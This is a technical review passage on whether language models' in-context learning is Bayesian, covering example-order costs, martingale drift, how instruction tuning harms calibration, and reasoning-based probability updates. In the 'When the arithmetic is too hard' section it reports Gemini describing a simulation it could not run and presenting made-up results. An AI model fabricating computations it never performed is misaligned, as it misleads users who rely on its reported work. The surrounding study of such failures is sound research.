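Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is convincing if the hypothesis means exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. They also considered whether an unusual prior could explain the results. To be so certain after a few flips, GPT-3.5 would need a strong prior close to the true bias, but such a prior would also make it more certain than usual after many flips, and it was less certain. Only a strong prior could explain Llama 2's results after many flips, but its results after a few flips rule that out. Discounting older examples would better explain why uncertainty shrinks slowly, because a forecaster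 that relies on the last few flips learns little from a longer list.

The long continuations are weaker evidence about ordinary few-shot prompts. Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short continuations because errors become more likely as a continuation grows. If a model has a small chance p of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong somewhere in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p at 1%, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A model that drifts after generating hundreds of flips might still predict the next flip well from real ones. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in base models, which predicted human text steadily while their own text drifted.

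Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observed examples before each continuation in these drift tests, so their results average over the order of those examples and do not measure how much that order matters. To measure that, one must give a model the same examples in several orders and compare its predictions.

### What order costs in log loss

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable. They argue that a forecaster should be judged by its log loss, and that the useful question is how much the order of the examples adds to that loss.

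Let b be the Bayesian prediction from a set of examples, and let q_g be the model's prediction when the examples come in order g. Let q̄ be the average of the model's predictions over all the orders. Then

average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The left-hand side is the extra log loss that the model pays, on average, for using one randomly chosen order. The first term on the right is what it would still pay after averaging its predictions over all orders. The second term, J, is the price of using a single order:

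J = Σ b(y) × [ log q̄(y) − average of log q_g(y) ]

where the sum runs over the labels y. To derive the identity, write out the average of log(b/q_g), then add and subtract log q̄. J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If a model ignores order, J is zero.

Suppose the right probability is 0.6 and there are two orders, for which the model gives 0.5 and 0.7. The first costs

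0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits

and the second costs about 0.033 bits. The average prediction is exactly 0.6, so averaging removes the whole cost. A single order therefore costs about 0.03 bits, all of it due to J.

By the same identity, averaging over orders doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong probability in every order. If the right probability is 0.6 and the model always gives 0.9, J is zero, but the excess log loss is 0.45 bits, much worse than for the model whose probability varied between 0.5 and 0.7.

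A small loss limits how much the order of examples can change the predictions. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the predictions for two random orders is at most twice the average KL divergence, measured in nats. But this limit is loose. An average loss of 0.02 bits, or 0.014 nats, still allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points between two orders. That difference may be acceptable over thousands of predictions, but it might matter to a doctor or a judge who sees only one of them.

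### Measuring the cost

Chlon and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models bare sequences of symbols and compared the models' probabilities for the next symbol with those of a Bayesian forecaster. With two symbols, the forecaster's prior counts as half an observation of each. The table gives the KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction after 256 observations.

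| Sequence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

These losses are small. With two symbols, the average gap in probability was about 4 percentage points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. Samanta and colleagues tested tuned Qwen 2.5 models of the same sizes in a chat and found that larger models often overshot. The results here therefore support the idea that the form of the question causes much of the overshooting.

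However, the researchers calculated these figures after mixing each model prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution, which with two symbols guarantees each a probability of at least 0.5%. This limits the loss when a model almost rules out a symbol. If the right probability is 0.05 and a model gives 0.0001, the loss is 0.38 bits without mixing and 0.10 with it. Mixing can also raise the loss, by up to 0.015 bits. Chlon and colleagues say that the mixed predictions are not evidence about the unmixed ones, so the table can't be used to judge how well an off-the-shelf model does.

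When they also averaged the predictions over orders, the divergence on two symbols fell to 0.002 bits for the 7B model and 0.001 for the 14B model. They calculated these figures in the opposite direction, as the divergence of the Bayesian prediction from the model's, so subtracting them from the earlier figures does not give J exactly. But the two directions nearly agree when the predictions are close, which suggests most of the small remaining loss came from order.

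After 256 observations, a forecaster who reports the observed frequencies does about as well as a Bayesian. The two differ most when data are scarce. After four observations of a four-symbol sequence, the 7B model's averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies by 0.76 bits. Much of that gap arises because the model gave some probability to symbols that had not yet appeared, while the observed frequencies give them none.

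The models did less well when they had to learn a relationship between numbers. Each prompt contained pairs of digits with a noisy linear relation, and the models predicted the second digit of a new pair. Without mixing, the 7B model lost 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. With two input digits instead of one, it still lost 0.32 bits after 100 examples.

### Where order sensitivity comes from

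A transformer needs position information to account for where each token appears in the text. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips, some with this information and some without. Shuffling the flips changed the predictions slightly under each of four common ways of supplying position information, but by no more than rounding error when it was absent.

They then altered Qwen2.5-7B, without retraining it, to restart its position count at each of 16 examples. This cut the variance of its predictions across example orders by a factor of 21, from a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points to less than 2. Its predictions also became slightly worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636 nats, probably because the model had learned in training to rely on the position information that the change removed.

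The loss from sensitivity to example order varies a great deal across ordinary benchmarks. For 1,200 MMLU questions with eight examples each, averaging the 7B model's predictions over 16 orders improved them by just 0.003 bits per question. On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, averaging over eight orders improved predictions by about 0.07 bits. When the prompt contained up to 60 passages of evidence in varying order, averaging improved predictions by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. The loss can therefore be small, but a user has to measure it for their own model and task.

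The GSM8K result also shows that example order may have little to do with calibration. Averaging lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.320 to 0.310, so nearly all of the miscalibration was common to the different orders. Dhar and colleagues also got only a modest gain from averaging over five orders.

Averaging over example orders can help with other kinds of consistency. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that predictions made with and without additional labelled points agreed better when the examples were permuted. But averaging over orders makes sense only when order carries no information. In a control task where the first example determined the answer, restarting the position count raised Qwen2.5-7B's log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

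### Repeated answers to one question

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of invented coin flips. They asked a model to write a long list of answers to one question, drawing each answer at random according to the probability it assigned to each option. The model could see its earlier answers, and the researchers recorded the exact probabilities of the options at every step. If the martingale property holds, these probabilities should stay the same on average throughout the list.

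For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about how varied its answers are, which steadies the later ones. They add that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model that only copied the mix of answers already on the list would also produce a stable average, even if that mix was poor.

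They propose two remedies. In the first, answer seeding, they ask the model the question several times in the usual way and put those answers at the start of the list. In the second, they fine-tune the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. They minimise the cross-entropy of the earlier prediction relative to a fixed target, the average prediction a few steps further on. The training never uses the correct answers. Both remedies reduced the drift, and combining them worked best.

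The table gives accuracy, ECE and log loss in nats for Llama 3.1 8B. "Direct" means asking once in the usual way, and both "seeded" columns use five seed answers.

| Test | Measure | Direct | List | List, seeded | Fine-tuned, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| | ECE | 0.107 | 0.127 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| | Log loss | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
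| ARC (science) | Accuracy | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| | ECE | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| | Log loss | 2.45 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| TinyMMLU | Accuracy | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| | ECE | 0.246 | 0.176 | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| | Log loss | 5.49 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.27 |

The instruction to write a list by itself cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 78% to 50%, so some of the early drift may come from an awkward prompt rather than from how the model normally answers. Seeding the prompt with five ordinary answers restored the accuracy, as one would expect.

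The effect on calibration was mixed. Fine-tuning with seeds gave the lowest ECE on two of the three tests, but seeding alone raised the ECE on CommonsenseQA while reducing the drift. Log loss improved more consistently, and by a large margin over direct questioning. Much of that improvement probably came from spreading probability over several answers, since the direct model's losses were so high that it must often have given the right answer almost no probability.

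OLMo-3-7B is a clearer counterexample. On TinyMMLU, its ECE was 0.094 with the unseeded list, where drift was worst, and 0.299 after fine-tuning with five seeds. TinyMMLU has only 100 questions, so chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.1 but does not explain a difference this large. For the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, however, seeding lowered the ECE from 0.281 to 0.113 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.224 to 0.146 on ARC. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing martingale violations makes a model consistent with itself but does not ensure that it is well calibrated.

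### Consistency and calibration are different properties

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still depend on order. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts flips of many coins, whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, by looking only at each coin's last flip. The forecaster gives heads a probability of 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. Both forecasts are calibrated because, on average, two thirds of the coins that just landed heads will land heads again, and one third of those that just landed tails will land heads next.

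This forecaster fails both consistency tests. Heads followed by tails leads to a prediction of 1/3, and tails followed by heads leads to 2/3, though the evidence is the same and the Bayesian answer is 1/2. The martingale property fails too. After heads, the forecaster predicts 2/3 for the next flip, but inventing that flip first changes the average prediction to

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

The forecaster wastes evidence. When the coin has shown one head and one tail, using a single order loses about 0.085 bits, and averaging over the two orders eliminates this loss.

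Conversely, a forecaster can pass every test of consistency and still be poorly calibrated. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.9 ignores the order of the flips, and inventing more flips never changes the prediction. On a fair coin, that forecaster is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, make the same point about Bayesian models in general. If a language model is exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that it behaves like some Bayesian model, but that Bayesian model may be wrong for the data. In one example, a transformer that had learned to fit straight lines made confident but wrong predictions for data from a curve.

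They therefore propose a test that uses real data. The language model extends the examples with invented ones and then generates further data sets. The researcher compares how well the model predicts these data sets with how well it predicts held-out real examples. If the real examples nearly always fit worse than the invented ones, the model is unsuitable for the task, even if it is consistent.

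Order sensitivity does rule out a stronger standard than calibration, which is that every prediction is correct. If a model gives different predictions when the same exchangeable examples are reordered, those predictions cannot all equal the posterior predictive, nor can they all match the true distribution. At least one is wrong, even if the errors cancel over many prompts.

Consistency and accuracy often go together, although neither guarantees the other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that forecasters whose answers to related questions about future events were more consistent with each other also tended to have better Brier scores. The strongest correlations came from checks on conditional probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that its trained method lowered a forecaster's Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.138.

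*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found a similar correlation for models that reason in writing before they give a forecast. It measured how well a model's initial probability predicted the direction of its later change, which a Bayesian's initial probability should not do. In 51 of 54 set-ups, models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Set-ups that violated the Bayesian requirement more had worse Brier scores on questions about future events, though the paper could not show this for decisions about which academic papers to accept. The trend in the results implied that even a set-up with no violation would have a Brier score only slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question.

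## Whether later training and written reasoning cause or cure the failure

Most of the badly overconfident models in these experiments had received further training after pretraining. The argument for calibration covers only pretraining, which minimises log loss on a broad range of text. If base models are calibrated and their tuned versions are not, the later training causes the overconfidence, and different training might fix it. Comparisons of base and tuned models mostly support this explanation. The effect of written reasoning is less clear, because some experiments find that it harms calibration and others find that it produces almost perfect probabilities.

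### Tuned models and unfamiliar distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models adjust their probabilities to an unfamiliar distribution that the examples reveal, such as one person's survey answers. The paper calls this ability in-context steerability and distinguishes it from using examples to bring out something the model can already do.

To measure it, they assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many record one person's judgments, such as survey answers or preferences between chatbot replies. Others are draws from a random distribution, or collections of interchangeable texts such as poems in one format. The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt described the task and gave a series of examples, and the researchers scored the model's prediction for each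 example given the earlier ones. They tried three prompt formats on every tuned model and kept the best, so an unsuitable format probably does not explain the results.

Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting a person's preferences between chatbot replies, which is close to the goal of the tuning. On eight ordinary capability benchmarks, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

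The effect on log loss was larger. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, log loss rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it rose in 11, stayed the same in 11 and fell in 3. On a task about choosing flights, Gemma was right about 41% of the time both before and after tuning, but its log loss rose from 1.32 to 4.06. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 1.7% every time would have a log loss of 4.06.

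Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning creates priors too strong for a few examples to override, or that it overtrains models on questions with one right answer. They did not test these explanations.

### Retraining on many draws from one source

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is also a form of post-training, and it uses ordinary log loss. Each training text describes a task and then gives many examples in random order. Only the answers count toward the loss. The description is left out one time in five, so that the model has to work out the task from the examples. The main version used about 38,800 texts, once each.

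The first answer in a text has no examples before it, so to minimise loss the model must spread probability in the right proportions over everything the description allows, then update on each answer as it appears. Because the order is random, the best predictor also treats the examples as exchangeable. A single pass through the data gives the model little chance to memorise the answers, and memorising them would break the link between log loss and calibration.

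Sorensen and colleagues tested the retrained models on data sources held out of training. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version and the Spectrum version.

| Task | Gemma base | Gemma tuned | Gemma Spectrum | Qwen base | Qwen tuned | Qwen Spectrum | Llama base | Llama tuned | Llama Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
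| Political opinions | 0.069 | 0.239 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.198 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Survey of values | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Number game | 0.029 | 0.163 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.041 | 0.194 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.189 | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Flight choice | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.228 | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.046 |

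Instruction tuning made calibration worse in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, raising the average error from 0.04 to 0.20. But Llama's tuned version was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five tasks. Instruction tuning therefore does not have to damage calibration, and Llama presumably differs from the other two families because its developers tuned it differently.

The examples used by Nakkiran and colleagues revealed little about the answers to their questions. The base-model results here fill part of that gap, because a person's earlier answers are real evidence about the next one. The base models' errors stayed between 0.012 and 0.084. Their probabilities could still be improved, since Spectrum Tuning lowered log loss in 14 of 15 comparisons with the base models, usually without changing accuracy.

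Sorensen and colleagues also applied their method to models that were already instruction-tuned. On multiple-choice tasks, the base models' log loss averaged 1.19 times that of the standard Spectrum models. The instruction-tuned models averaged 2.62 times before retraining and 1.08 times after it. A fairly small amount of training therefore restored the ability to learn from examples, which suggests that instruction tuning had not destroyed it.

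Much of that gain may come from practice with the prompt format. When the researchers trained on 3,900 texts of ordinary capability questions, the multiple-choice loss was 1.03, the same as with 3,900 texts from their own collection. Their data helped more when the model had to match a whole distribution from a description alone. But on general benchmarks, the retrained models did about as well as base models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones.

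The researchers separately tested how closely the models matched the true distribution on seven datasets, giving them a description and a question but no examples. They report that the tuned models were further from the true distribution than the base models on every task, but their figures show one exception in 21 comparisons, where tuning brought Llama closer on random draws from an urn.

### Which stage does the damage

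Developers usually tune a model in several stages, and most publish only the final result. OLMo-2 models are also published from the earlier stages, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested them after each stage. The prompt stated a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one draw. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's draws and the stated distribution.

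| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Every stage of later training made the draws worse, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did about as much harm as preference optimisation. In the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, preference optimisation did most of the harm. The two results concern different tasks and small models, so the relative harm of each stage probably depends on how the developer trains the model.

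More training is not harmful in itself. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions of further tokens without instructions, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. The researchers also added increasing fractions of the instruction-tuning update to the base model's weights. Qwen's distance rose from 0.198 with none of the update to 0.459 with all of it. The prompt was the same throughout, so the chat format cannot explain the whole effect.

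### Why fine-tuning with log loss can cause overconfidence

The harm from SFT is puzzling, because SFT minimises log loss just as pretraining does. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) offers an explanation. Log loss encourages calibration on text like the training text, but a test such as MMLU looks little like the instructions and helpful replies used in SFT, so the model's calibration has to generalise to unfamiliar material.

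They cite a theorem that limits the error on such material. The limit is the error on the training data plus several other terms, one of which is

d / σ_min

where d is the number of features the model computes from its input and σ_min measures how far those features vary independently of one another. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. This lowers σ_min and raises the limit. However, a higher limit only permits a larger error, and the theorem assumes a much simpler predictor than a language model. The explanation is plausible but unproven.

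Their remedy is label smoothing, an older technique that changes the training target. The target normally gives the correct token a probability of 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, it gives that token 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among all the tokens, including the correct one. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, for models the researchers tuned on three public instruction collections.

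| Instructions | Smoothing | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.343 |
| | Yes | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | No | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.341 |
| | Yes | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | No | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.353 |
| | Yes | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the error every time and changed accuracy by at most about a percentage point. The error also depended heavily on the choice of instructions. Without smoothing, Llama's error was 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca but 0.038 after tuning on OpenHermes, which is as low as the errors of many base models. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that chat models were sometimes better calibrated than the base model they came from.

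Smoothed log loss is not a proper loss. With four possible labels and a smoothing rate of 0.1, a label with a true probability of 0.7 gets the lowest loss at

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1/4 = 0.655

so a perfect learner would end up slightly underconfident. In a language model, the smoothing covers the whole vocabulary and barely affects the ideal balance between one answer letter and another. It probably helps mainly by discouraging extreme scores. Huang and colleagues prove that the extra term works much like a penalty on the gap between the highest score and the others.

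They also found that smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama more than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They argue that a small network with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident. Gemma 2 2B is small and has a large vocabulary, yet it had the worst errors in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on its scores, which is odd, because a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach. Their results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, also need checking, because the figures after tuning on Alpaca are identical to three decimal places for Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 2B.

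### Rewards for the best guess

Later stages of training replace log loss with a reward, and many rewards favour certainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. It argues that developers damage calibration because they optimise accuracy and measure nothing else.

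If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, for instance, a model rewarded for correct guesses does best by always answering "heads", while one trained with log loss does best by giving heads a probability of 0.75.

Reinforcement learning can also aim at a distribution if the reward does. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answer each prompt many times. They scored each answer by comparing its target probability with its frequency among the other answers to the same prompt:

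reward = 2 × (target probability − frequency among the others)

If the target for heads is 0.7 and 90% of the other answers are heads, another "heads" gets a reward of −0.4 and a "tails" gets +0.4. Training then makes tails more common until the frequencies match the target.

Before this training, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that the prompt described as landing on heads 0.5% of the time. Afterwards it gave 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct figure, and its probabilities remained far from correct on kinds of distribution that the training had not included. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning does not have to push a model towards a single answer. The method requires a known target distribution for every training prompt, which developers rarely have for real questions.

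### Bayesian updates when the prompt states the rules

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether written reasoning helps models update probabilities correctly. They tested Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B with reasoning switched off, then retested the last three, which also have a reasoning mode, with it on. All five models had been through post-training, so the results cannot show what pretraining alone achieves.

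One of their two environments, ProteinWorld, is an invented science, so the model cannot rely on remembered facts. Each world has eight fictional proteins, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. The prompt states how every attribute varies within each protein, what each experiment measures, how likely each protein was at the start and what the experiments have shown so far. The model must give a probability for each protein.

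In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and each attribute follows a bell curve. In a smaller example with four proteins, all equally likely at first, an experiment returned −1.4657. For a protein called Xylocorein, the attribute has a mean of −0.7836 and a variance of 0.4302, so the height of its bell curve at −1.4657 is 0.354. For Nebulase, the height is 0.012. The other two proteins make the result almost impossible. Bayes' rule therefore gives Xylocorein

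0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967

and Nebulase 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. It chose the right protein and ruled out the right two, but it was much too unsure. With reasoning, it worked through the same arithmetic and got 0.967 and 0.033.

The researchers measured error by the KL divergence from the correct probabilities p to the model's probabilities q. In this direction, the divergence penalizes a model most for ruling out something still possible. To avoid dividing by zero, they raised every q to at least 0.000001. A protein with a true probability of 0.26 that the model rules out therefore contributes 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.000001), or about 3.2 nats. Gemma's answer of 0.643 and 0.357 has a divergence of only 0.32 nats.

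Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from the correct ones within a few experiments, and the weaker models did little better than chance. With reasoning, the divergence on the simple version fell close to zero however many experiments the history contained. The remaining mistakes came from arithmetic errors or from running out of tokens before finishing the calculation. The models also often used thousands of tokens to recheck an answer that was already correct.

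### Twenty questions

The other environment is the guessing game Twenty Questions, played with 40 animals. Nobody can say exactly how likely a "yes" is to a question like "Is a badger large?", so the researchers took those probabilities from the model itself. The game therefore tests whether the model is consistent with its own judgments, and a model could pass even if those judgments were wrong.

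Suppose the answers so far are that the animal swims and that it is not larger than a dog. When asked about each answer separately, the model gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 if the animal is an otter, and 0.4 and 1 if it is a rat. Multiplying gives 0.76 and 0.40, so if these are the only candidates, the otter should have a probability of 0.76/1.16, or about 0.66. If the model is then asked how well each animal fits both answers together and gives 0.99 for the otter and 0.10 for the rat, the otter's probability is 0.99/1.09, or about 0.91, which contradicts the first result.

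Reasoning reduced these contradictions for all three models, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This comparison is less clean than the one in ProteinWorld because Filbry and colleagues read token probabilities from the models when reasoning was off but asked the models to state probabilities when it was on. Some of the improvement may come from that change of method.

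### When the arithmetic is too hard

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another through squares and other nonlinear functions, and each experiment's noisy result depends on several of them. No formula gives the answer, so the usual approach is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random sets of attributes for each protein and checks how well each set fits the results.

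The researchers gave this version to Gemini-2.5-Pro under several conditions. The table shows its answers in one example with four proteins.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
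| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini identified the right method, described running a simulation it could not run, and reported made-up results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it argued from the typical value of each attribute and ignored how widely the values vary. It therefore ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. The KL divergence works out at about 1.1 nats for the made-up simulation and 4.9 for the approximation, because it rises steeply when a model gives almost no probability to answers that have a substantial chance of being correct.

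When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein, and its answer was off by about as much as random sampling would explain. Not every model invents a simulation when it cannot run code. Gemma-4-31B correctly identified that it could not and went straight to an approximation.

### The cost to an experimenter

Wrong probabilities can also lead a scientist to run the wrong experiment. Filbry and colleagues chose each next experiment by its expected information gain, or how much its result should reduce the entropy of the current probabilities on average. In the Xylocorein example, the correct probabilities have an entropy of 0.15 nats, while Gemma's answer without reasoning has 0.65. A program that relied on Gemma's answer could use its next experiment to distinguish between two proteins that the evidence had already nearly separated.

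To measure how far the models fell short, they ran each task once with the model's probabilities and once with an ideal Bayesian forecaster that chose its own experiments. They then compared how much probability each finally gave to the true answer. Without reasoning, every model ended at least 30 percentage points behind the ideal forecaster in both environments. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal forecaster on the simple protein task, and Gemini matched it on the hard one when it could also run code.

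Badly chosen experiments account for only part of the 30 points. A model that misreads its final evidence would fall behind even if its experiments had been perfect. Separating the two effects would require running the ideal forecaster on the model's evidence and again on evidence from experiments it chose itself, then comparing the results.

### Confidence on ordinary questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and state how likely they were to be right. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before running it. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

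The average combines overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, Llama 3.1 70B stated 90% confidence and got 38% right. On reading questions from the SAT, GPT-o3 stated 76% and got 98% right. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so a single figure for overconfidence depends heavily on the mix of questions.

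To control the difficulty, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within 1 year, when the true figure was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when it was 92%.

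The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on this task than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. They may have memorized the life tables, and the researchers found strong signs of this in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and half of GPT-o3's. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs, and its ECE was still only 0.040.

The two groups differ in more than reasoning. All 11 models were prompted to write a short explanation first, so the comparison is between models with different training. Models labeled as reasoning models were also not always well calibrated on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% confidence on the logic puzzles but got 42% right.

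In another task, the researchers showed the models prewritten answers, about half of them false, and told each model that the answer was its own. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, while GPT-o3's averaged 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user, which may explain some of Claude's overconfidence.

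A model's stated probabilities also depend on whether its earlier answers are in the same chat. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Pro in separate chats about the 2028 US presidential election. It gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win and a 55% chance that someone else would, which add up to 105%. When each question had its own chat, the answers from three models usually contained a contradiction in more than half of such sets of questions. When the questions shared a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it counts any difference, however small, and the models' answers vary randomly between chats.

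### Stating a probability and sampling an answer

Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning produces nearly exact probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that it makes base models underconfident. These findings are compatible because they concern different probabilities. In ProteinWorld, the probability is the model's written answer. Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed.

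Suppose a prompt states that a coin lands on heads 75% of the time. A model that reasons well will answer "0.75" every time if it is asked 50 times for the probability of heads. If it is asked 50 times to predict the next flip instead, it may answer "heads" every time, because that is the best guess. The answer of 0.75 is correct, but using the share of "heads" predictions as the probability would give 100%.

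*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared how accurately GPT-4o describes a distribution with how accurately it samples from one. When asked to write out a distribution specified in the prompt, the model was off by a total variation distance of 0.03, but when asked for single draws, it was off by 0.52. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the sampling error only to 0.43, and adding examples to the prompt reduced it only to 0.50.

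Giving GPT-4o an explicit procedure for drawing at random did not help much either, with a distance of 0.48. Reasoning can carry out a calculation but cannot supply the randomness that a fair draw needs. For example, a procedure might say to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if it is 70 or less. When asked for a random number in that range, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls, so it would answer A far too often.

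The protein results also do not show that reasoning helps a model learn a probability from examples, because the prompt supplied every rule. Learning from examples differs little from applying supplied rules when the examples are coin flips, since a model that reasons can count the heads and tails and apply a formula. A model judging a lukewarm film review has nothing comparable to count. He and colleagues found that when models reasoned about future events, they tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, which a Bayesian forecaster would not do.

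Tuning seems to make models better at using a stated rule but often worse at learning from examples. Gupta and colleagues found that base models almost ignored a coin's bias when the prompt stated it but learned it from the flips. Tuned models that reason can use a stated rule almost perfectly, but many of them are worse than their base versions at learning a distribution from draws.

A user of a reasoning model should therefore ask it to state a probability rather than rely on the token probabilities of its final answer. Michael and colleagues note that the model's written explanation may already have settled that answer.
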